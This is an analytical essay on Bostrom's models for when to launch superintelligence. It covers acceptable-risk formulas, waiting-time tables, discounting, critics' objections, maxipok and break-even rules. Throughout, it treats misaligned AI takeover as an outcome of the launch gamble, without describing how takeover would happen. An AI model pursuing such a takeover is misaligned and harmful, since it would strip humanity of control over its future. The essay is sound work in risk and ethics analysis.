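If the only options are to launch today or never, people with 40 years left to live should accept any risk of failure below about 97% for a chance at 1,400 years, as the report's opening calculation showed. The chance of success only has to be above 40/1,400, or about 2.9%.

Bostrom also gives a general rule. Let x be the chance that a launch fails and kills everyone, m₀ the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance of death stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m, so here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

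x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The table gives the highest acceptable risk for two lifespans. In the second case, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as now** | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| **Twice as good** | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| **Ten times as good** | 99.7% | 93.3% |

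The 97% figure therefore depends on superintelligence stopping ageing or making life far better. A one-in-three risk is still very high for 20 more years of life, and many people would refuse it.

The rule also depends on failure meaning immediate death. Some commenters on the paper objected that failure could be worse, for example if a few powerful people used an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude for centuries. Suppose a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years so bad that each one cancelled out a good year. The highest acceptable risk would then be 1,360/2,800, or about 49%. But failure could be milder. Bostrom stresses that x is the chance that AI kills everyone, which may be lower than the chance that it is misaligned. If a misaligned superintelligence left people to live out their 40 years, launching would be worthwhile no matter how likely misalignment was.

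In a footnote, he adds that x could stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. By this measure, a 90% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 90% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would consider the second plan monstrous. One could defend the gamble as fairer because everyone faces the same odds and nobody gains from a neighbour's death. But choosing the second plan's victims by lottery would also give everyone the same odds, and that plan would at least leave survivors.

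### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. In the paper's basic timing model, the risk of a failed launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. To work in continuous time, Bostrom converts g into a rate r = −ln(1 − g), which is about 0.105 when g is 10%. The risk at time t is then p₀e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining years are

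E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the years of ordinary life a person can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer when the current risk is P. Per year of waiting, a person has a chance m₀ of dying first and losing a prospect worth (1 − P)/m₁. In return, the person gets a year of ordinary life, and the launch becomes safer by rP, which is worth rP/m₁. The costs and benefits balance when

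m₀(1 − P)/m₁ = 1 + rP/m₁, which gives P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

People should launch as soon as the risk falls to this level. Since the risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), the wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the risk is already low enough. This matches the formula in the paper's appendix. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches 18.6%, which takes about eight months.

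The table gives waits for several starting risks, and its last column gives the launch level from the formula. One entry differs from Bostrom's published table, which gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the same as the entry beside it. His formula gives 31.4 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the same mistake.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% | Launch when risk reaches |
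|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never | 97.1% |
| **1%** | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| **10%** | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years | 18.6% |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

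The longest waits come when progress is slow but still useful. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, a short wait gains most of the benefit. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, most people alive today would die before the risk fell much, so people alive today should launch even at a 69% risk.

Never launching is best only in the top right corner, where the risk is above 97.1% and research does nothing to reduce it. If research makes any steady progress, the risk eventually falls far enough to justify launching, though perhaps long after everyone now alive has died. Yampolskiy's beliefs are close to this corner. He once suggested that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI to 2%, but even then the 98% risk would be too high if only years of life count. Someone with his beliefs should therefore refuse to launch for selfish reasons too. But if life after success would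 be twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises to 98.6%, and the same person should launch.

The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, as some commenters said, but it has little effect on when to launch. If life expectancy after success were a million years and the risk fell by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reached 19.2% instead of 18.6%. Once life expectancy after success is long enough, the best time to launch is mainly the time that gives people the best chance of getting that longer life, and this doesn't depend on how much longer it would be.

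### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

In the timing model, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as one next year. Many people would give the later year less weight, so Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year worth about 3% less than the one before. Forty expected years are then worth about 18 of today's years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

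He then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which raises the acceptable risk again. Next he allows for diminishing returns, so that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. The table adds these changes one at a time. The limits in the middle column follow from his formulas, and the waits are his own results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

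| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Years of life only** | 97% | 9.4 years |
| **With a 3% discount rate** | 44% | 11.3 years |
| **And life twice as good** | 72% | 6.7 years |
| **And diminishing returns** | 61% | 8.4 years |

These changes greatly affect the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, but they change the best waiting time by only a few years. If people can wait for research to cut the risk, they don't need to accept a 44% or 97% risk. Assuming a better life after success also has a limited effect. Even if success were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should still wait whenever the risk was above 34% and falling by 10% a year, because the better chance of success would outweigh the delay.

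Impatience can make a person want superintelligence later or sooner, depending on its main benefit. An impatient person cares less about a longer life, so they wait longer if that is the main benefit. They want superintelligence sooner if the main benefit is a much better life that starts straight away.

The assumption about diminishing returns deserves more doubt. Bostrom values a life of n years at n^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly extra years lose their value. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical result from studies in health economics. He also remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Yet someone with γ = 0.26 would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, only slightly less than the coin flip's 50%. The people in those studies were presumably thinking about ordinary lifespans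 and medical choices, so their answers may be a poor guide to a gamble like this.

The next table applies his formula to other values of γ, without discounting or any change in the quality of life.

| γ | Highest risk worth taking to double a lifespan | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 97% |
| **0.26** | 40% | 93% |
| **0.5** | 29% | 83% |
| **0.9** | 7% | 30% |
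| **0.99** | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Someone who would accept at most a 7% chance of death to double their remaining life should accept at most a 30% risk from superintelligence. When γ is 1 or more, this formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk is acceptable. People can therefore care only about themselves, share Bostrom's beliefs about what superintelligence could achieve, and still reject most of the gambles he considers worthwhile.

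### When safety research speeds up and slows down

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them, and slower progress once the easy discoveries run out. In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on.

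In this scenario, people should wait about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each wait ends exactly when research slows down. The risk can still be very high after the wait, at about 26% if it started at 50% and about 40% if it started at 99%. His advice to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it comes from this model.

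He also considers people who don't know how dangerous their system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and they run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Such tests can reveal a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario above, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. But in a similar scenario with faster progress in the middle years, testing moves the average launch about two years earlier and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people whose system has passed several tests feel safe enough to stop waiting.

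Better safety work therefore doesn't always make a launch safer, because people can use some of the improvement to launch sooner. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should take even bigger risks. For this reason, he warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

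### Whose life expectancy?

A launch date that suits the average person, who has 40 years left, is too late for many old people and too early for most children. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the basic formula, someone with eight years left should favor launching at once, because they would accept any risk up to 54%. Someone with 60 years left should favor waiting almost 13 years, until the risk is down to 13%.

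Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off people, as many ethical theories do, favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. He accepts that many old people would wait longer for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

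He also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. On this view, an early launch is much harder to justify, because it could deprive the young of a full life and would give the old little they still need. He rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that a 900th year would be worth as much as a 30th, which his calculation without diminishing returns assumes.

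### Does the premise decide the answer?

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist, so the loss of later generations counts only where someone alive today would mind. He also limits himself to "mundane" considerations, which excludes "arcane" ones such as aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and the moral status of digital minds. He calls these relevant and important but harder to analyse.

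The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers these limits dangerous. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences, which may include wanting humanity to continue. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He also fears that politicians and AI executives will remember the paper's conclusion and forget its limits, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one point of view.

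Häggström is right that the paper sometimes favours launching immediately at a 95% risk. In the basic model, however, launching immediately is best only if research makes no progress. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the best choice is to wait almost 17 years. His point about consent is harder to answer. A majority might refuse a gamble that would raise their own life expectancy, and calculating life expectancy doesn't settle whether anyone may overrule them.

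The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper. Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison gives the patient's preferences no role and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the options. He added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that studying complicated ethical questions one part at a time can help.

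Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this part was hardly worth studying. If humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the current generation, and only AI can provide it, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. He compared this to asking what someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing other people should do. He also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet everything on a slim chance of living forever. Under the now-or-never rule, any chance above 2.9% would have justified the bet, and if our ancestors had taken many such bets, we almost certainly wouldn't be here.

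Bostrom answered that governments usually take an even narrower view than his, spending far more on current citizens than on future generations and caring relatively little about people in other countries. He had also written earlier papers from the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave. Another commenter argued that most people do care mainly about those already alive, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He expected that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died.

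Habryka seems right about how much the premise matters. The commenter who found the mistake in the table also asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months for selfish people and 11 years for people willing to make that sacrifice. The longer wait lowers life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. Someone could prefer it while giving future generations much less weight than people alive today.

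Habryka also complained that the paper states some conclusions without repeating its assumptions, and its wording offers some evidence of this. In the version on Bostrom's website, it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, whereas in the LessWrong version this is only "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the claim depends on how effective safety research is and on what medicine can do without superintelligence.

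### Longer lives without superintelligence

If ordinary medicine could stop ageing within the next few decades, people would have much less reason to hurry to build superintelligence. One commenter on LessWrong complained that the paper studies progress in safety in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Suppose that, without superintelligence, medicine has a 20% chance of giving the average person 1,400 years, and that they would live 40 years otherwise. Life expectancy without superintelligence would then be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 years, and the highest acceptable risk in a choice between building it now and never building it would fall from 97% to 78%.

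The effect on timing is also large. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 40 years left to live should wait 9.4 years, until the risk at launch is 18.6%. With 80 years left, they should wait about 15 years, until the risk is 10%, and with 200 years left, about 24 years, until it is about 4%.

Bostrom considers this possibility but doesn't give it a probability. He says that if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them could expect to still be alive. He also tests a case in which mortality falls, as soon as AGI becomes available, to the level he expects from a successful launch. In the scenario described above, with a risk that starts at 50%, this raises the best wait from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if he also halves the discount rate to 1.5%.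 People who were no longer dying of old age would still want to launch eventually if it would make their lives much better.

The commenter also asked why the paper doesn't mention cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If cryonics works, someone who dies before the launch could still benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods already work, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. He said anti-ageing medicine would be more popular, but progress has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

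He added that waiting also exposes people to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the collapse of civilisation. If people could protect themselves from ageing and these dangers, he thought, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly. The complaint is therefore a good reason to fund research on ageing, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. It is a weaker reason for people who are already old to wait, since they might not live to benefit from that research.

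### Why some economists accept far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate a tolerable risk of extinction of about 0.0028% for one set of assumptions, or roughly one in 36,000. It may seem impossible to reconcile this with Bostrom's 97%, but any simple gamble of this kind follows the same rule. The gamble is worth taking when

x / (1 − x) < gain from success / loss from failure.

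In Bostrom's simplest case, success adds 1,360 years of life and failure takes away 40, so the gain is 34 times the loss. For the limit on acceptable risk to be 0.0028%, the loss has to be about 36,000 times the gain.

The difference comes largely from how quickly extra benefits lose value, which economists call the curvature of utility. Economic models of AI usually measure its benefits as higher consumption of goods and services. A second car is worth less to most people than the first, and a tenth is worth hardly anything. In Bostrom's simplest model, by contrast, the last year of a very long life is worth as much as the first.

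For consumption, economists often use a γ of 1 or more. With γ = 2, the value of consuming an amount c is a constant minus 1/c. Someone who now consumes 1 unit gains 0.5 if consumption doubles, and can never gain more than 1, however rich AI makes them. But they lose 1 if consumption halves, and 999 if it falls to a thousandth. If death were as bad as that last fall, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth would be 0.1%. Curvature limits what people can gain from growth, so the acceptable risk depends on how bad death is compared with that gain. A figure as low as 0.0028% follows only if the loss from extinction is enormous compared with anything growth could add.

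Strong curvature doesn't always lead to such a low acceptable risk. Suppose a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it, and γ is still 2. The value of a year is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at present and never exceeds 7. The highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth is one in seven, or about 14%, which is far above 0.0028% but far below 97%.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones studies how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on the curvature parameter γ. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. If γ is 1 and a year of life is again worth six times current consumption, the planner should run it for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times as rich but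 carry a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, the planner should switch it off after about four and a half years, at a total risk of only 4%.

Jones found that the planner should accept much more risk if AI also lets people live longer. In the example with γ = 2, unlimited wealth justified a risk of 14%. Doubling everyone's remaining life, with no increase in wealth, would justify a risk of up to 50%, because each extra year is worth as much as an ordinary year now, while more consumption only makes existing years slightly better.

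Even people who consider only their own interests should therefore accept only a small risk from superintelligence if they expect it mainly to make people richer. They can reasonably accept a much larger risk if they expect it to stop ageing, unless extra years of life lose their value almost as quickly as extra possessions do.

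## Weighing the two outcomes for all future generations

On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, a long wait for superintelligence can be worthwhile even if most people now alive die before it ends. But if the only alternative to launching is never to build it, and so to give up most of humanity's future for good, the same view can favour launching at risks as high as Bostrom's 97%.

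### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated minds. Over the whole supercluster, that makes about 10³⁸ lives a century, or 10²⁹ a second. If simulated people don't count, and each star supports ten billion biological people instead, each second of delay still prevents more than ten trillion lives.

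Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though delay also loses value, because never settling space would lose far more than settling it late. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity had one billion years to use them, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of the total, about the same as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of existential risk. He concludes that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

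Later writers often use his phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction. A reference entry, also titled *Astronomical waste*, suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping the original phrase for the loss from delay. This distinction blurs if superintelligence is never built. If people couldn't settle space without it, the delay would never end, and the loss would be as great as from failing outright.

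### What the argument assumes

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, identifies four assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion:

- Value is proportional to resources, so settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
- People now alive are replaceable. If everyone died painlessly and a different civilisation carried on our work, that would not be bad.
- Delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation will be.
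- A good life in the distant future counts for as much as one today.

Barnett finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling, but they matter to very different degrees.

The case for patience is stronger if value doesn't grow in proportion to how long the future lasts. If value has a ceiling, the last 1% of a billion years adds less than 1% of the value, while extinction still destroys all of it. However, a ceiling also reduces how much the future outweighs the interests of people alive today.

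Replaceability matters much more. Suppose again that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, that two centuries of research would cut this to 1%, and that some other disaster has a 5% chance of striking first. We can score each option from 0 to 1 on two measures, the share of a 1,400-year life that existing people can expect and the chance that humanity gets its long future. Launching today scores 0.8 on both. Waiting scores about 0.03 on the first and 0.94 on the second. Launching today is therefore better overall if existing people get more than about 15% of the weight, and most voters and parents would probably give them more than that.

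In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for developing AI quickly largely because of what it could do for the billions of people now alive. He says that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks him to justify a choice by its effects over billions of years. That seems true, but most other choices, such as where to build a hospital, have no real chance of ending humanity.

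Barnett thinks the assumption about the eventual civilisation is weak on empirical grounds, since a long delay gives human values time to change. If a delay raised the chance of success from 80% to 81%, a fall of about 1.2% in the value of the resulting civilisation would cancel the gain. Ten million years is more than 30 times as long as our species has existed, so nobody can be confident that human values would change so little. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10 million years, but a weaker reason to hurry, because values might also improve, for instance if people came to treat animals better.

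The figure is most sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, going from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of about 12 years. Bostrom is right that some discounting would still leave the waste enormous, but even a little greatly reduces how long a delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. Utilitarians usually reject discounting here, because a life isn't worth less for coming later.

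A real danger acts like a discount rate, but nobody can reject it on principle. If something else has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, 12 years of waiting uses up the gain. Bostrom's 10 million years is therefore the delay that a reduction in risk would be worth if waiting were otherwise safe, not advice about how long to wait.

Danger after the launch matters too. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because a civilisation that stays in danger has less of a future to save. If the yearly risk remained at 0.01% forever, humanity could expect about 10,000 more years. Cutting today's risk by one percentage point would then add about 100 years of civilisation instead of 10 million. The astronomical numbers depend on a very long period of almost perfect safety,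 which is part of what people hope superintelligence would bring.

### Why maxipok can't rank the two outcomes

Bostrom also states his advice to reduce existential risk as a rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok. Under this rule, someone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok is little help in choosing between a takeover and permanent non-development. Both are existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definitions, so maxipok counts both simply as failures. Suppose a fast policy has a 50% chance of a good superintelligence and a 50% chance of a takeover that leaves nothing of value. A cautious policy has a 49% chance of a good superintelligence and a 51% chance of a peaceful world that never builds one. Under maxipok, the fast policy is better by one percentage point. But if the good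 outcome is worth 1 and the peaceful world is worth 0.1, the cautious policy has an expected value of about 0.54 (0.49 + 0.051), compared with 0.5 for the fast policy.

We could try to fix this by not calling the peaceful world a catastrophe, but it would then count as fully OK, and the cautious policy's score would jump from 49% to 100%. Someone who thought the peaceful world barely good enough would have to treat it as equal to the best possible future. The advice would depend almost entirely on whether the loss was "drastic", and people can reasonably apply that word differently.

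### Are futures either saved or lost?

Following maxipok would do less harm if nearly all futures were either excellent or worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues against it. Bostrom had written that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

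In the paper's main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. The paper splits the effect of any such choice into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the action, and K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding values of the future if humanity avoids it. Here the first part is 0.01 × 1 and the second is 1 × (−0.05), so the world government lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04. Under Maxipok, only the first part counts, so the world government is the right choice. A worldwide halt that relied on permanent surveillance could have the same flaw.

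One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would gradually find its way to the best one. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Another defence is that value has a low ceiling, so most surviving civilisations would end up near it. Such a limit is more plausible for good things than for bad ones, since it is hard to believe that adding more torture eventually stops making the world worse. If badness has no similar limit, futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

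The hardest defence to assess, according to the paper, is that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the alternatives, so a civilisation that misses them achieves almost nothing. Even if this is true, different groups could control different parts of space. If half the galaxies went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that splitting space among very many groups would make the total value more predictable, because their differences would average out. That would give some support to Dichotomy, but only if there were very many groups and nobody could influence the average.

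Another reader objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful, and that Bostrom had presented maxipok only as a rule of thumb. The reader also suggested a weaker Dichotomy, that most ways of getting permanently stuck short of the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of their value. This is a fair defence of maxipok as a general guide, but the rule still fails here, because a world worth 9% of the best future is much better than a world worth nothing, and the cautious policy would still have been the better choice at 9%.

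Simple rules do have a practical advantage. As another reader noted, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values should shape the future. But to apply maxipok to AI, those governments would first have to decide whether a permanent halt was an OK outcome, and people disagree about that.

Focusing only on survival also overlooks how much better the future could be if humanity survives. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future after that to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating every catastrophe would add 2% of the best future's value. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill acknowledges that improving these futures may be harder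 to make progress on than preventing catastrophe, and regards the two as roughly equal priorities.

### A break-even rule

To compare the two outcomes, we need to give each a value. Let a good outcome from superintelligence be worth 1, permanent non-development be worth *n*, and a misaligned superintelligence be worth *m*, with an empty universe at 0. If a launch has a chance *p* of ending in misaligned superintelligence, it is worth (1 − p) + pm. Launching is therefore better than never launching when

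p < (1 − n) / (1 − m),

as long as *m* is below 1. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| Value of never building it (*n*) | Takeover worth −1 | Takeover worth 0 | Takeover worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.001** | 50% | 99.9% | Any risk |
| **0.1** | 45% | 90% | Any risk |
| **0.5** | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| **0.9** | 5% | 10% | 17% |

Let *n* be the value of a future without superintelligence, as a fraction of the value of a good future with it. If *n* is tiny, almost any gamble on launching is justified unless a takeover would be worse than an empty universe. If *n* is a hundredth, as Soares's "orders of magnitude" implies, people should accept a 99% chance of an empty universe over never launching. Someone who completely agrees about how hard alignment is, but thinks *n* could be 0.9, should refuse any risk above 10%.

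The "any risk" entries are stranger. If a world run by misaligned AIs is worth more than a human world without superintelligence, even a certain AI takeover is better than never building superintelligence. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that, for total utilitarians, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and "plausibly approximately neutral". If so, *m* could be close to 1, and it wouldn't matter much whether humans or AIs were in control. Someone who finds these entries absurd may therefore be rejecting total utilitarianism rather than making a mistake about AI.

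A small chance of terrible suffering can have the opposite effect. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that if the value of a future has a low upper limit and no lower limit, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good, because there are about that many star systems within reach. A takeover with a one in 10²⁰ chance of such a future would have an *m* of about −100, and the highest acceptable risk would be at most about 1%. But nobody can estimate a chance that small, and a human civilisation without superintelligence might have a similar chance of ending that way. The paper treats such results as a problem for views with an upper limit and no lower limit.

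The rule also depends on what "good outcome" means. Setting its value at 1 is harmless if 1 stands for the future people would probably get after a safe launch, but misleading if it stands for the best future they could get. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and a safe launch leads on average to a future worth only 0.1, as MacAskill's numbers suggest. The highest acceptable risk is then (*g* − *n*)/(*g* − *m*), where *g* is the average value of the future after a safe launch, *n* is the value of never building superintelligence, and *m* is the value of a takeover. If *n* is 0.05 and *m* is 0, this comes to 50%. Setting *g* to 1, the value of the best future, would give 95%, which is far too high for a society that would waste most of what superintelligence offered.

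### When building later is possible

The break-even rule compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most people who want a halt propose neither. Suppose *n* is 0.001, a takeover is worth 0, and launching today carries a 90% risk of takeover. Launching today is then worth 0.1, or 100 times as much as never launching. But suppose waiting has only a one in five chance of leading to a launch with a 5% risk. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19, nearly twice as much as launching today.

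The argument for a quick launch therefore depends on a good chance that waiting means superintelligence is never built. Suppose the risk from launching is 30% today and would be 5% after 50 years, and that a successful launch is worth 1 and a takeover or any other extinction is worth 0. If never building superintelligence is also worth 0, launching today is better only when the chance of that outcome after waiting is more than about 26%. If never building it leaves a peaceful world worth 0.5, the chance must be more than about 56%.

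The risk of a halt becoming permanent is probably fairly low, since a lot would have to go right for one to last thousands of years. If a tenth of long halts never ended, waiting would be worth at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, compared with 0.7 for launching today. But the case for waiting is much weaker if research makes little progress. If the risk fell only from 30% to 25%, and a failed wait were worth nothing, a 7% chance of the wait failing would be enough to make launching today better.

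### How long to wait

Binder's 2021 model turns this into a choice of date. Bostrom describes it as a minimal model that trades the background risk of waiting against the one-off risk of a launch. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, and let the risk of a failed launch start at P₀ and fall continuously at a rate *r*. If people launch after *t* years, the chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch then succeeds is

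e^(−ht) × (1 − P₀e^(−rt)).

As in Bostrom's model for individuals, the best date comes when the cost and the benefit of waiting slightly longer are equal. At a launch risk of P, the cost is h(1 − P) a year and the benefit is rP, so they balance when

P = h / (h + r).

People should launch once the risk falls to this level, or at once if it is already lower.

Suppose the risk starts at 30%, *r* is 5% and *h* is 0.1%. Humanity should wait until the risk is about 2%, which takes roughly 55 years. Waiting gives humanity about a 93% chance of success, compared with 70% if people launch today.

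The answer changes if we use an individual's yearly risk instead of humanity's. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. The formula then gives a threshold of 2.5/(2.5 + 5), or about 33%, so a 30% risk is already low enough and this person should want to launch at once. With the same forecasts about AI, the recommended launch moves 55 years earlier because most people die within decades, while humanity can go on without them.

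The next table gives other combinations, all starting from a 30% risk.

| Yearly background risk (*h*) | Launch risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | 341 years | 100 years | 32 years |
| **0.1%** | 119 years | 55 years | 20 years |
| **1%** | Now | 12 years | 9 years |
| **2.5%** | Now | Now | 5 years |

These are illustrations, since nobody knows *h* or *r* to within a factor of ten. When research is slow, the best choice is a very long wait if the background risk is low, but an immediate launch if it is high. In the 55-year example, the exact date matters much less than avoiding an immediate launch. Waiting half or twice as long still gives about a 90% chance of success, and only a wait of more than 350 years would be worse than launching today.

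In the model, it is always best to launch superintelligence at some point, even if it can never be perfectly safe, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. If research could never push the risk from superintelligence below 10% and the other numbers stayed the same, the best wait would be about 49 years, with a launch at a risk of nearly 12%. Launching would no longer always be best if people could make the world steadily safer without superintelligence and live well in it.

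In its simplest form, the model has the same weakness as maxipok. A successful launch is the only thing that counts, so a peaceful world that never launches is worth no more than a dead one. We can correct this by adding a yearly chance *k* that a halt becomes permanent, and by using *n* and *m* again. People should then launch when

P = (h + k − kn) / [(1 − m)(h + k + r)].

If *k* is 0.1% and both outcomes are worth 0, the best wait falls from 55 years to 41. If the permanent halt is instead worth 0.5, the best wait is 47 years. With no chance of a permanent halt, it is 44 years if a takeover is worth 0.4 and 68 years if a takeover is worth −1. In these examples, disagreements about the value of either outcome change the best wait by a decade or so, but they can reverse the answer to the now-or-never question.

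Whose survival is counted matters more. A government that thought its country had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use that figure for *h*. If it cared only about its own country, it would want to launch after 12 years, at a risk of about 17%. That is more than 40 years before the best date for humanity in the same example, and people in every other country would share the risk.

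## Policies if misaligned superintelligence is the main worry

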